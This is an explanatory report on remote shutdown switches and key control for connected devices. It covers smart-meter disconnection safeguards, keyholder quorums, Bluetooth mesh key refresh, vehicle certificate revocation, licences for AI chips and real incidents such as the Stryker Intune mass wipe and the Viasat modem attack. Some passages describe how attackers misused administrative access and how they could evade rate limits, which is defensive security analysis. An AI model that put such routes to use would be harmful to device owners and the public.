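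In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of an $800 AI robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Moxie relied on a language model on remote servers to hold conversations, so it could stop talking when the company closed. Embodied then released a final update that lets the robot connect to OpenMoxie, a free server program that runs on the owner's computer. A company can send such an update only if it still has the staff, the signing key and the servers. Manufacturers would do better to write the update before the product goes on sale and leave a copy with someone who can release it.

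McPherson (2020), in *Architectures for Securing Low-Cost IoT*, proposes designing devices to work without the manufacturer's server. A small gateway in the home controls who may operate the devices, and messages from outside travel through a distributed hash table, a directory shared across many computers. He built a version and found that it added little network traffic. The devices would keep working if their manufacturer closed, but there would be no central server through which to withhold renewal of a hacked device's permission.

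Customers often can't tell a withdrawn service from an ordinary fault. Google ended software support for the first Chromecast in 2023. When the device stopped working for some owners in May 2026, many suspected Google of disabling it to sell newer models, as Shrivastava reports in *Google fixes Chromecast glitch after outage sparks forced upgrade concerns*. Google said the fault was temporary and repaired it. A few months later, an update to the Google Home app stopped some people from setting up older Chromecasts, which caused the same confusion until Google fixed it, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google finally brings some relief to older Chromecast owners*. A signed notice stating the date service will end would let the device and its owner tell a planned closure from a fault.

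### Devices that erase themselves

Owners abandon devices too. A discarded security camera may still hold the passwords to its old home's Wi-Fi and to the server that stores its recordings. Remote wiping doesn't help if the camera never goes online again. *A Trigger for the Autonomous Decommissioning of Smart Devices* (Mangar, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a device to detect that it has been removed from its home and erase its own secrets. The method, designed by researchers at Dartmouth College and the University of Illinois, requires Wi-Fi and a software update but no new hardware.

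The device treats its neighbours as evidence that it is still at home:

1. While the home's Wi-Fi access point is working, each device broadcasts a signed message in its own time slot. The others count how many neighbours they hear and keep a long-term average.
2. If a device loses the access point, it freezes that average and starts a short-term one.
3. After each round of broadcasts, it divides the short-term average by the long-term one.
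4. If the result stays below a threshold for several rounds in a row, the device erases its secrets.

With a threshold of 0.5, a device that normally hears five neighbours and loses three has a ratio of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, which counts towards erasure. A device that loses three of twenty has a ratio of 0.85 and keeps operating. The signatures stop a thief from faking the neighbours, and timestamps stop replays of old broadcasts.

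The expected delay is

(R<sub>s</sub> + R<sub>d</sub>) × (N × S + I),

where R<sub>s</sub> is the number of rounds in the short-term average, R<sub>d</sub> the number of rounds below the threshold before the device acts, N the number of devices, S the length of each time slot and I the pause between rounds. Seven rounds of each kind, at 25 seconds per round, would give 350 seconds, or just under six minutes.

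Mangar and colleagues simulated 1,976 combinations of settings and tried eight of the best on ten ESP32 boards, a cheap type found in many smart-home products. In each of 24 runs, they switched off the access point and carried one board out of range. That board erased itself every time, between 7 and 86 seconds later than expected. (For five of the eight settings, the expected times they list equal R<sub>s</sub> rounds alone, with nothing added for R<sub>d</sub>, so these delays are approximate.)

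Two boards that had stayed in place also erased themselves. Both used the same settings, with time slots only a tenth of a second long, and heavy Wi-Fi traffic was blocking the broadcasts. After the researchers lengthened the slots and sent more copies of each message, the error did not happen again. In two further tests, ten devices ran for three days, almost entirely without an access point, and none erased itself by mistake.

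These are good results for a prototype, but the sample is small. In the 21 runs that used the other seven settings, boards that stayed in place had about 135 chances to erase themselves wrongly, and none did. The true error rate could still be around 2% per outage, which would be too high for a house full of devices that loses its Wi-Fi every few months.

A power cut could be a bigger problem. The tests switched off only the access point, but a blackout also turns off every neighbouring device that runs on mains electricity. A battery-powered door sensor might then detect almost no other devices, register as having left home and erase its passwords within minutes. Requiring a full day without signals before erasure would prevent most such mistakes, but would give a thief a day to extract the data.

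The design also doesn't work for a device with no neighbours, and it does not yet notify the owner when a device has erased itself. If the access point stays off for many days, the devices' clocks may drift too far apart for them to recognise one another's messages. Mangar and colleagues leave the erasing to the manufacturer and assume the owner has a backup.

The trigger would not detect a manufacturer's closure, because the device would still be at home among its neighbours. To detect a closure, the device could check for a signed monthly message from the manufacturer and treat a year without any as a sign that the company had closed. Erasing everything would be the wrong response in this case, so the device could instead delete its cloud passwords, disconnect from the internet and keep working for whoever is in the house.

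## Holding the keys and limiting their misuse

Every design so far relies on somebody to guard a signing key or an administrator account and to use it properly. Electricity companies faced this problem early, because they wanted a remote off switch in every home. In *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of Cambridge examined what could go wrong with the hundreds of millions of smart meters that Europe and the United States were about to install.

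### The off switch in the electricity meter

In one worst-case scenario, an attacker takes over the central system that controls a country's meters and orders them all to disconnect. The attacker also changes the meters' keys, so the suppliers can't reconnect anyone. Electricians and householders use jump leads to bypass the meters, and some of these people are killed. Millions of homes have no power for days or weeks, and replacing the meters takes years.

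The attacker might not need the disconnect command. A prepayment meter cuts off the supply when its credit runs out, so a huge price rise would have the same effect. A faulty software update could also cut off the supply. Anderson and Fuloria pointed out in *Smart meter security* a year later that meters can accept as many as 200 instructions, and some combinations may have unintended effects. They also describe a costly repair in Soweto, South Africa, where customers discovered that their prepayment meters jumped to maximum credit when the voltage dropped, and the utility had to replace 55,000 of them.

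Electricity suppliers wanted the remote off switch in smart meters mainly to collect debts. In Europe they generally couldn't cut off people who didn't pay, but they could move them to prepayment. Doing this by hand took a court order and a home visit, while suppliers could switch a smart meter remotely. This would save them money, but the whole country would bear the risk of a blackout.

In *On the security economics of electricity metering*, Anderson and Fuloria said it was not at all clear what a "secure" meter was. A utility needs to be able to disable any meter to prevent theft, but a government that fears sabotage has good reason to want nobody to be able to disable them all. Yet governments may also want to use the switch, for example to share out power cuts more fairly during a shortage. Anderson and Fuloria worried that a future government might black out families who missed an energy-saving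 target, though they saw no immediate threat.

They proposed that a meter warn the household and wait 14 days before switching to prepayment, which would expose a mass attack before it took effect. The customer could also press a button to release a reserve of about 20 kWh. At 8 kWh a day, roughly what a typical British home uses, that would last two and a half days. They ruled out an unlimited "on" button because people would use it to avoid paying.

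A 14-day delay is no use in a power shortage. For shortages, the proposal is to raise the price instead of cutting the supply, for example from 15p to 150p per kWh for two hours, and let households decide what to switch off. But this brings back the danger of an attacker using prices to empty prepayment meters, since £20 of credit buys only 13 kWh at 150p, compared with 133 kWh at 15p.

Recovering from a stolen key is harder. If an activist stole the signing key of a supplier with four million customers, other suppliers could take over those customers and restore their power, provided every meter also held the other suppliers' public keys. But then a thief with any one supplier's key could take over every meter in the country. Anderson and Fuloria therefore suggest that two suppliers, or a supplier and the regulator, should have to approve a takeover. The regulator's equipment could normally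 limit takeovers to a few thousand a day.

That cap would slow the rescue as much as the attack. At 5,000 a day, moving four million customers would take 800 days. Somebody would need the power to lift the cap in an emergency, and attackers would try to gain that power.

Each meter would also contain two public keys from its manufacturer. The manufacturer would normally use one of the matching private keys and keep the other for emergencies, perhaps in a bank vault that the regulator could open only with a court's permission. This protects against a hacker who steals the everyday key over the network, but maybe not against an employee with access to both keys.

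### Britain's checks on mass disconnection

Britain chose a central design in which one licensed monopoly, the Data Communications Company (DCC), carries messages between suppliers and meters. In 2010 Anderson, Fuloria and Leverett, in *Data Privacy and Security for Smart Meters*, called this design unlikely to work, because its timetable was unrealistic and it did little to help new companies enter the energy-saving business. They also warned that a central system would be much more vulnerable to an attack on the disconnection switch, and complained that the government devoted only four pages of its consultation to security and expected people to trust officials with the rest. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, did work on the system from a very early design stage, according to official evidence quoted in Techdirt's *UK Government Says Smart Meters Can Definitely Be Trusted*.

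Many of the rules are now public. To disconnect a home, a supplier and the DCC both have to take part:

1. The supplier sends a request to the DCC.
2. The DCC translates it into the meter's format and returns the result.
3. The supplier checks that the translation matches its request, then signs it.
4. The DCC counts the command against its limits. If there is room, it adds its own authentication code and forwards the command.
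5. The meter checks the supplier's signature and the DCC's code before it obeys.

An intruder at the DCC can't forge the supplier's signature on a disconnection command. Breaking into the supplier's systems would let them sign any number of these commands, but the DCC counts how many the supplier sends.

A supplier sets a limit on how many commands of each type it can send over a period of between one minute and 30 days, according to the Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, part of the industry's rulebook. The DCC quarantines any commands over the limit and alerts the supplier. The DCC also limits the total from all suppliers, according to the Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection*. These combined limits could catch an attacker who had broken into several suppliers and stayed under each one's limit. More than 40 million messages a day cross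 the network, according to DCC, too many for anyone to find such an attacker by reading them.

Until June 2023, if a supplier forgot to set a limit, none applied, even to critical commands such as disconnection. The DCC's *Anomaly Detection Threshold (ADT) June 2023 Release user guidelines* (2023) announced that a missing limit on a critical command would count as zero, so the DCC would quarantine every such command. The same release introduced a compulsory daily limit on the request that installs a new supplier's keys when a customer switches. In Anderson and Fuloria's worst case, replacing the keys makes the blackout permanent.

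An attacker might try to raise the limits first. To change them, the supplier has to send a signed file with a higher sequence number than the last, which prevents anyone from replaying an old file. The DCC takes up to 72 hours to process the file, or 24 if the supplier can justify the urgency. If the numbers don't fit its guidance, the DCC phones a senior officer at the supplier, using contact details it already holds. This call matters because it can catch a limit that is too high to be useful. The sample entries in the DCC's guide allow 999,999 requests a day, presumably as a placeholder, and a supplier that copied them would have almost no protection if nobody queried the number.

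Once the DCC has quarantined commands, the supplier has 120 hours to send back a signed file that marks each one "Release" or "Delete". The DCC then has up to 24 hours to act on it. Quarantine could also delay efforts to restore supply, because a supplier that tried to reconnect a million homes at once would probably exceed its reconnection limit.

Another weakness of the quarantine was that suppliers originally learned about it only by email. The Smart Energy Code Company's *SECMP0008 Modification Report* (2017) warned that a supplier that missed the email might keep resending the blocked commands and overload the network. Scottish Power proposed sending automatic alerts to suppliers' software, which was estimated to cost the DCC £980,000. The current procedures require an alert for every quarantined command.

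An attacker can still disconnect homes slowly enough to stay under the limits. The limits also do nothing about malicious code inside the meter. ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* quotes Nick Hunn, a wireless consultant, who warned that a programmer at a metering company could insert code to turn off every meter on a chosen date a year later. No command would cross the network, so the DCC would have nothing to count. The main defence is to inspect the meters before installation. Britain has a certification scheme for this, and NCSC's *CPA Security Characteristic Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2021) sets out the requirements. According to a notice in that document, the industry code's security sub-committee took over the scheme from NCSC, the government's cybersecurity centre, in October 2024.

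### What each keyholder knows and wants

For any kind of device, a keyholder needs good enough information to decide, a reason to decide well, and some protection against people who would force the decision.

| Keyholder | What they know | What they want | Who can force them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | What the device is for and who would suffer if it stopped, but rarely whether an intruder controls it | A working device, even if it attacks strangers | A court, or a fraudster on the phone, usually one owner at a time |
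| Manufacturer | The software, its flaws and often the state of the whole fleet | Sales, repair income and a good reputation | Its home government, a new parent company or a blackmailer |
| Network operator or utility | Traffic, location or unpaid bills | Paying customers and few calls to the help desk | Its regulator and the government that licenses it |
| State | Intelligence about attackers, but little about any one device | Public safety, and sometimes political control | Its own courts, if they are independent |
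| Group | Whatever the members share with one another | A compromise between the members | Someone who can pressure enough members at once |

The owner is a natural choice to hold the shutdown key for a device that can harm only its own household. Someone else needs to hold the key for a hacked camera used to attack strangers, because the owner may not notice or care. The owner of a smuggled AI chip can't hold its key.

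Manufacturers usually hold the key because they already sign the software updates. They know the most about the device, but a single employee, lawsuit or government order may be enough to make them misuse the key. One sensible way to divide the power is to let whoever sees the evidence propose a shutdown, and require approval from someone a mistaken shutdown would harm. For Victoria's inverters, a manufacturer that found an intruder could propose a mass shutdown but would need the grid operator's approval.

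### Stolen keys and lost keys

The design of the switch determines whether theft or loss of a key is worse. A stolen stop key can shut down every device that accepts it, and a lost renewal key stops every device once the device's permission to run expires. A lost stop key or a stolen renewal key leaves devices running when they should stop.

Someone who wanted to cause a mass shutdown would therefore steal a stop key or destroy a renewal key. Petrie plans for both dangers with his AI chips. He would keep encrypted backups of the renewal key in several places in case one is destroyed, but each backup is another copy that someone could steal. Backups make more sense for a renewal key, since losing every copy would stop everything, than for a stop key, which a thief could use to cause the shutdown.

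Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who stole one key could unlock only one batch. This helps only if the keys are kept in different places, or at least held by different people.

A stolen key is also harder to replace in some designs. A meter that keeps its keys in memory can accept a new one signed with the backup key. Petrie's chips have their public keys hardwired into the circuit, so they would accept licences signed by the thief for as long as the chips worked, unless the designer had included a way to retire a key.

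A device that combines a stop command with an expiring permission should have a separate key for each. If one key did both jobs, either its theft or its loss could shut down the whole fleet.

### Requiring three of five keyholders

A quorum protects against both theft and loss. Suppose five people hold one key each, and an order is valid if any three sign it. Each holder has a 2% chance of being compromised, by a thief or a bribe for example, and a 10% chance of being unreachable when needed. If p is the chance that something happens to one holder, and the holders are independent, the chance that it happens to at least three of them is

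10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. For misuse, p = 0.02 gives

0.0000768 + 0.0000008 + 0.000000003 ≈ 0.000078, or about 0.008%.

The group can't act if three or more are unreachable, because only two or fewer are left. With p = 0.1, that chance is

0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%.

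A single keyholder with the same habits would have a 2% chance of misuse and a 10% chance of being unreachable, so the quorum is much better on both. Other quorums trade one risk for the other:

| Who must sign | Chance of misuse | Chance that nobody can act |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with no substitute | 2% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
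| Any 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 8% |
| All 5 | 0.0000003% | 41% |

Requiring two of five keyholders to approve a shutdown may be better for a factory robot, which can stand idle safely but might injure someone if nobody could stop it. Requiring three or four suits a switch that could black out a city.

A 0.9% chance of failure is tolerable for a stop order needed once every few years. But a million devices need 46 renewals a second, which is too many for five people to sign. In practice, the quorum would authorise a server to sign renewals for a limited time. If the authorisation lasted only a day, the group would fail to renew it about three times a year (365 × 0.0086 ≈ 3.1). If it lasted a week and the group tried to renew it every day, it would lapse only after a week of failed attempts.

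All of this assumes that one keyholder's problems are unrelated to another's, which is often untrue. The five may use the same brand of security hardware, log in through the same company or live under the same government. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance of a flaw or a court order that gives an attacker all five keys. The chance of misuse then rises from 0.008% to about 0.11%, roughly 14 times higher. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared weakness, so adding more keyholders of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

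Reachability has the same problem, because the blackout that makes an order urgent may also disable everyone's phones. A 2% chance that all five are unreachable together would raise the chance of failure from 0.9% to about 2.8%.

Keyholders can also be tricked into signing the wrong thing, even when their keys are safe. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve each large transfer. The thieves had altered the web page on which the approvers checked the transfer, so the approvers saw an ordinary payment when they were actually signing over control of the account. People who approve a shutdown from the same dashboard could make the same mistake, so at least one of them should check the evidence and the list of target devices without relying on that dashboard.

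### How people have misused remote switches

Most of the known attackers didn't break any cryptography. They logged in to a system that was supposed to send commands and sent some.

In early 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns were sounding for no reason. They had bought the cars on credit from Texas Auto Center, which fitted a box that let it disable the ignition or sound the horn when a buyer missed a payment. The box couldn't stop a moving car. Police arrested a man the dealer had laid off. The dealer had closed his account, but police said he got in with a colleague's password. The trouble went on for about five days, until the dealer reset everyone's passwords.

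A daily cap on shutdowns would have helped a great deal. The dealer had the box in about 1,100 customers' cars and probably needed to disable only a few of them on any day. With a limit of five a day, the attacker could have disabled about 25 cars over the five days, and hitting the limit on the first day could have raised an alarm.

The attack on Stryker, a large American maker of medical equipment, was much bigger. On 11 March 2026 the company announced that a cyberattack had disrupted its network worldwide and that it had no evidence of ransomware or malware, in a notice reproduced in Guardz's *The Stryker Story*. Companies use Microsoft Intune to manage their staff's computers and phones, and can use it to remotely wipe a lost or stolen laptop. The attackers took over administrator accounts, created new ones with full powers and sent wipe commands through Intune, according to ThaiCERT's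 *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems*.

SOCRadar cites a BleepingComputer source who said the attackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. McCann (2026), in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*, reports that the attackers claimed more than 200,000 systems. The lower figure is more credible because the attackers had reason to exaggerate, though it depends on one anonymous source. According to SOCRadar, Stryker had not publicly confirmed the full sequence of the attack.

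Intune can require a second administrator to approve a wipe, but an attacker who can create administrators may be able to create the approver too. No single administrator should therefore be able to create or change an approver's account. An hourly cap on wipes would limit the damage if the approval step failed. A cap of 100 would have limited the attackers to 300 devices in those three hours.

An operator's management network can be just as useful to an attacker. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers used a badly configured remote-access system to enter the network that managed Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe went offline, including several thousand in Ukraine. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though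 the turbines kept running. Viasat said the modems were not permanently unusable, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to restore service.

Sending commands in small batches would probably have saved most of those modems. If the management system had paused after sending such a command to 1% of them, the operator would have had time to notice that they weren't coming back online. CIDER would also have helped, because its latches protect the recovery code from anything an attacker sends.

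Manufacturers are sometimes suspected of misusing their control over a device. In 2022 a Polish workshop serviced several trains made by Newag, which then wouldn't start. The workshop hired three hackers from a group called Dragon Sector, who reported that the trains' software contained hidden locks. One version immobilised a train that had spent days at a competitor's workshop. Others were triggered by a replaced part or a certain date. The group reported such locks in more than twenty trains. Newag denies installing them and has taken the researchers to court. The locks worked without a remote command, so approvals and caps on commands would not have stopped them.

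A public log might expose misuse of a remote switch if it covers software as well as orders. Certificate authorities already record new website certificates in public logs, so that anyone can spot one that shouldn't exist. A train manufacturer could similarly be required to log a fingerprint of every software version it installs. Buyers could then have an independent expert inspect a version and check that their trains run that exact version. A device with a remote switch could also refuse any stop order that lacks proof of being logged. A keyholder could still abuse the switch, but not secretly.

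Foreign vendors have also been involved in at least one shutdown. In November 2024, some inverters in the United States made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working and displayed a message that they weren't allowed to be used there. Deye was in a commercial dispute with Sol-Ark, which sold Deye-made inverters in America under its own name. Deye attributed the shutdown to an automatic authorisation check. Reuters could not determine how many inverters were affected. No emergency required the inverters to stop that day, so the missing limit was a delay. A month's notice would have given their owners time to object, complain to a regulator or buy something else.

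### Access that nobody is known to have misused

Other reports about foreign vendors describe only what the vendors could do. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. Such a radio could let someone bypass a firewall. The report didn't show that anyone had used one to shut anything down, and a manufacturer may leave a spare radio in a product for innocent reasons, such as using the same circuit board in several models.

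In 2025, Oslo's public transport authority, Ruter, tested a bus made by the Chinese company Yutong at an underground site that blocked outside signals. It found that Yutong could reach the bus over a mobile connection to update its software and diagnose faults, and that this access extended to the system controlling the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable, though Ruter found no sign that it had done so. Ruter also tested a bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, which couldn't receive software updates remotely.

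Ordinary updates need much the same access as sabotage, so a test like Ruter's can show that sabotage is possible but gives little evidence that anyone intends it. The number of Yutong buses in a city still matters, because one order could stop them all. The most direct limit on misuse is a local override. Ruter said it could remove the SIM card to disconnect the buses from the internet while keeping local control. The buses would then miss security updates. Ruter also planned to delay incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached a bus. The buses would still benefit from updates, but this approach requires people who can tell a bad update from a good one.

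A bus operator should be able to override a shutdown and keep its buses running against the manufacturer's wishes. An override is less suitable for devices whose owner may be the person the shutdown is meant to stop, such as AI chips, which a smuggler should not be able to keep running.

### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published the company's case against building kill switches into its chips. China's internet regulator had just summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and some American lawmakers wanted chips to report their location. Reber argued that a switch in every chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit, and that hospitals, banks and other essential services use these chips. He also argued that customers abroad would stop trusting American technology if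 somebody in America could turn it off.

He rejected the comparison with a phone that its owner can find or wipe remotely. The phone's owner chooses to use that software, whereas a switch in the hardware gives control to someone else. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned the chip.

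The Clipper example supports him less than it seems to. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, but it did not let strangers read their messages. The equivalent for an AI chip would be an owner unlocking it, which would make the switch useless but wouldn't endanger a hospital.

The danger to hospitals depends on the design. If chips were designed to shut down on command, a thief with the key could turn them off. With Petrie's expiring licences, a thief could only keep chips running. To stop them, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the renewal key or block new licences until the old ones ran out, and the hospital would have some days to react. Petrie also requires that nobody be able to use the locks to prevent legitimate work or steal data, but no one has yet built a chip to test this.

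Nvidia already holds the key that signs its chips' firmware, and a thief who stole it might be able to disable chips with a malicious update. A licensing system would add a new risk to this one. But such risks are no more a reason to reject every switch than they are to stop signing firmware, and a switch whose design anyone can inspect is not a secret back door.

Reber's commercial argument is harder to answer, because a customer in another country might accept that no thief can turn off its chips and still not want to depend on the US government for next week's licence. Petrie suggests that several parties, possibly including the countries in an international agreement, could share the power to authorise chips. If any two of five keyholders could issue a licence, a foreign government with one key would need only one ally to keep its chips running, even if the other three refused to renew.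 But the same rule would let any two keyholders keep chips running that the other three wanted to stop.

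## Stopping devices that connect directly to one another

Most of the switches described so far rely on a server that can block or withhold something. Britain's DCC can hold back a disconnection command, and CIDER's hub can withhold its signature from a ticket. Members of a peer-to-peer network pass messages directly to one another, so no single computer can refuse service to all of them.

If one device in the network cuts off another, the rest may keep relaying its messages. An order to stop has to travel from device to device, so it arrives at different times, and a device that is switched off or out of range may never get it. A hacked device can block the order, which matters most when it is the only link to a group of others.

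A shutdown order can spread quickly between devices that connect directly to one another. If one device starts with the order, and every device that has it passes it to one new device each minute, the number doubles every minute and reaches 1,024 after ten minutes (2<sup>10</sup>). The order spreads more slowly in real networks, because devices often contact neighbours that already have it.

### A mesh with one owner

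The easiest case is an office building with a thousand Bluetooth lights, switches and sensors. They form a mesh, in which devices relay messages to others that are out of radio range. One company owns them all, so nobody disputes its right to remove a device. But in what engineers call a trashcan attack, someone could use the keys stored in a discarded lamp to get into the network.

Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Mesh Networking security overview*, from the industry body behind the standard, describes three types of key:

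- every member holds the network key, which lets it relay messages;
- devices that do the same job, such as lighting or door security, share an application key, so a lamp can relay a message to a door lock without being able to read it;
- each device has its own device key, which it shares only with the provisioner, the phone or computer that adds devices to the network.

The provisioner can order a device to erase its keys and leave. However, a reply in *BLE mesh adding and removing nodes*, a thread on the chipmaker Nordic Semiconductor's support forum, warns that this doesn't guarantee the device will obey. To be sure, the owner has to change the keys on all the other devices. Nordic Semiconductor's *Removing a node from a Bluetooth Mesh network* explains the procedure, called a key refresh:

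1. The provisioner removes the banned device from its list of members.
2. It sends a new network key to each remaining device, encrypted with that device's own key. For now, the devices keep sending messages with the old key.
3. When they all have the new key, the provisioner starts phase 2. The devices now send messages only with the new key but still accept both.
4. When they have all reached phase 2, the provisioner starts phase 3, and the devices delete the old key.

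The banned device may also hold application keys, which the owner has to replace in the same way.

The provisioner can announce each phase to a single device and let the change spread from there. Devices regularly broadcast a short message called a beacon, which their neighbours use to change phase. Beacons are normally about 10 seconds apart, but some devices can wait up to 600 seconds, so a change passing through six such devices in a row could take up to an hour. Sending the announcement to every device individually is faster.

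The banned device can't read messages sent with the new key, but the other devices accept its messages until they reach phase 3. An intruder could therefore still switch lights on and off during phase 2. An owner dealing with an intruder will want to reach phase 3 quickly, but an unplugged lamp would miss the new key, and the owner would then probably have to add it to the network again by hand.

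Nordic's phone app can reset a device but can't yet replace keys, so an owner who has only the app can't complete a ban. The provisioner is also a single point of failure, because anyone who steals its store of device keys could carry out a key refresh and lock out any device they chose.

### Replacing a key with fewer messages

Sending out the new key is slow. When the owner removes one of 1,024 devices, the provisioner has to send 1,023 separate messages, because the device keys are the only ones that the removed device doesn't share. At one second per message, this would take 17 minutes, and each application key would take another 17.

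Wallner and colleagues (1999), in *Key Management for Multicast*, recommend a "key tree", which needs far fewer messages. Suppose a network has eight devices, A to H. As well as its own key and the network key, each device shares one key with its partner (A with B, C with D and so on) and another with its half of the network (A to D, or E to H). To remove H, the server replaces the three keys that H shared:

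1. It sends a new pair key to G, encrypted with G's own key. This takes one message.
2. It sends a new half key to E and F, encrypted with their pair key, and to G, encrypted with the new pair key. This takes two messages.
3. It sends a new network key to A, B, C and D, encrypted with their half key, and to E, F and G, encrypted with the new half key. This also takes two messages.

That makes five messages instead of seven. The saving is small here, but doubling the size of the network adds only two messages. A tree for 1,024 devices has ten levels, so a removed device shared ten keys with others. Replacing each key takes two messages, one for each branch below it, except that the lowest key needs only one because the other branch is the removed device. The total is

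2 × 10 − 1 = 19.

Wallner and colleagues give a consistent figure of 21 messages for 2,048 devices. Putting several keys in each message reduces the 19 messages to 10 larger ones.

Another method needs only one message to remove a device. Each device stores a secret number for every other device, but not its own. When the server announces that device 20 has been removed, all the others combine device 20's number with the network key to make a new key. Device 20 can't do this because it doesn't have its own number. But if the server later removes device 21, the two removed devices can work out the new key together, because each holds the other's number.

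| Method | Messages to remove one of 1,024 devices | Keys or secret numbers on each device | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate messages | 1,023 | 2 | Slow in a large network |
| Key tree | 19, or 10 larger ones | 11 | A device that misses one message may be unable to decrypt the next |
| One secret number per device | 1 | 1,025 | Removed devices can help one another back in |

Eleven keys of 16 bytes take up only 176 bytes, so even a cheap sensor could store them. But a key tree doesn't reduce the work of checking, because the owner still needs to know that all 1,023 devices have the new key before starting phase 3.

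Bluetooth mesh sends new keys to each device individually, as Nordic Semiconductor's *Bluetooth Mesh network security* explains. An owner can reduce the number of messages by dividing the network into subnets, for example one for each hotel room. If a room has eight devices and the banned one held only that room's keys, replacing the subnet key takes seven messages, one to each remaining device.

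### Vehicles that exchange warnings

Some cars can broadcast signed warnings to other people's cars, for example about ice or hard braking. A hacked car could report an accident that never happened. Revoking its certificates makes other cars ignore its warnings, but it can still drive.

Cars sign their messages with a series of temporary certificates, called pseudonyms, because a car that always used the same certificate would be easy to track. Under the European standard, the authority refuses to issue new pseudonyms to a banned car and lets the existing ones expire. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), other devices could keep accepting a banned car's warnings for up to seven days if it loads a week's supply of pseudonyms at a time. A car that came with three years' supply wouldn't need to ask for more until it ran out.

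The American design sends revocation lists to every car instead. Long lists take longer to arrive, and cars often lose their connection. *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) looks at giving each car only the part of the list it needs for its trip and having cars pass the lists on to one another. This helps, but there is still no fixed limit on how long a ban takes to reach every car.

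Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials*, designed a system that does have a limit. It requires a "trusted component" in each car, a protected piece of hardware that holds the keys and signs the warnings:

1. The authority regularly broadcasts a signed "heartbeat" containing the time and a list of newly revoked pseudonyms. Cars can pass it on where coverage is poor.
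2. The car's main computer gives the heartbeat to the trusted component, which checks the signature.
3. If the list contains one of the car's own pseudonyms, the component stops signing warnings. This is called self-revocation.
4. Otherwise, the component moves its clock forward to the time in the heartbeat. It has no other trusted source of time.
5. The component stamps each warning with the time on this clock, and other cars reject any warning older than a set age, T.

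An intruder who controls the car's main computer can withhold heartbeats from the component, but this stops the component's clock, and other cars soon reject its warnings as too old.

Suppose T is 30 seconds and the authority revokes a car at noon. If the intruder withholds every later heartbeat, the car's warnings never carry a time after 12:00:00. A car with an accurate clock rejects them after 12:00:30. But an honest car's clock may also be up to 30 seconds slow, in which case it reaches 12:00:30 at 12:01:00. The longest time between the decision and the end of accepted warnings is therefore

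T + T = 2T = 60 seconds.

Scopelliti and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of events that would break a security claim. The check confirmed that no car accepts a banned car's warnings once the receiving car's clock is more than T past the revocation. The second T depends on the assumption that honest cars' clocks never fall more than T behind. As with any expiring permission, the time needed to detect the hacked car is additional.

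A component also locks itself if it receives a message stamped more than T ahead of its own clock. The authority can therefore keep the list short by dropping each pseudonym after T, because any component that missed the entry will lock itself when it receives a current message. In a model with 800 pseudonyms, a fifth of them belonging to attackers, the list had fewer than 17 entries 99.99% of the time. With 16 entries of 64 bytes each and 520 bytes for the time and signature, a heartbeat is 1,544 bytes. Sending one per second takes only about 12 kilobits per second.

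The researchers also ran two-hour simulations of 400 vehicles, a tenth of them malicious, with T set to 30 seconds. They dropped 40% of the heartbeats and delayed another 40%. Each simulation included more than 600 revocations.

| What the revoked car does | Time until other cars stop accepting its warnings |
|---|---|
| Passes every heartbeat to its component | Median 17 seconds |
| Withholds heartbeats that list its pseudonyms | Median 32 seconds, and under 40 seconds in 99% of cases |
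| Withholds them, but other cars also check the list themselves | Median 20 seconds |
| Has to guess which to withhold, because they are encrypted | Rarely more than 30 seconds |

The simulated network faults did not permanently lock out any honest vehicle. The results exclude cases in which other cars had accepted the last warning before the revocation, so the ban often worked faster than these figures suggest. But the simulation revoked pseudonyms at random, so it didn't test how quickly a real system would detect false warnings.

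The design depends heavily on a connection. A car parked overnight has to contact the authority before it can send warnings again. A car that receives no heartbeats for more than 30 seconds, perhaps in a long tunnel, could lock itself on the way out. Scopelliti and colleagues argue that jamming the radio would disconnect cars under any system, so it does little extra harm here. That seems to understate the harm, because an ordinary connection returns when the jamming stops, while a locked component stays locked until the authority restores it.

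A longer T makes such mistakes rarer. With T at 15 minutes, a ban could take up to 30 minutes, which is still much shorter than seven days. But a longer T doesn't help against physical attacks, which Scopelliti and colleagues exclude even though the attacker may own the car.

### How somebody shut down Mozi

Criminals also build peer-to-peer networks, partly so that the police have no central server to seize. Mozi, a botnet of routers, cameras and other devices, spread through weak or default passwords. It infected more than 1.5 million devices after its discovery in 2019, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The infected devices communicated through the distributed directory that BitTorrent file-sharing programs use. Chinese authorities arrested Mozi's creators in 2021, but the botnet kept running.

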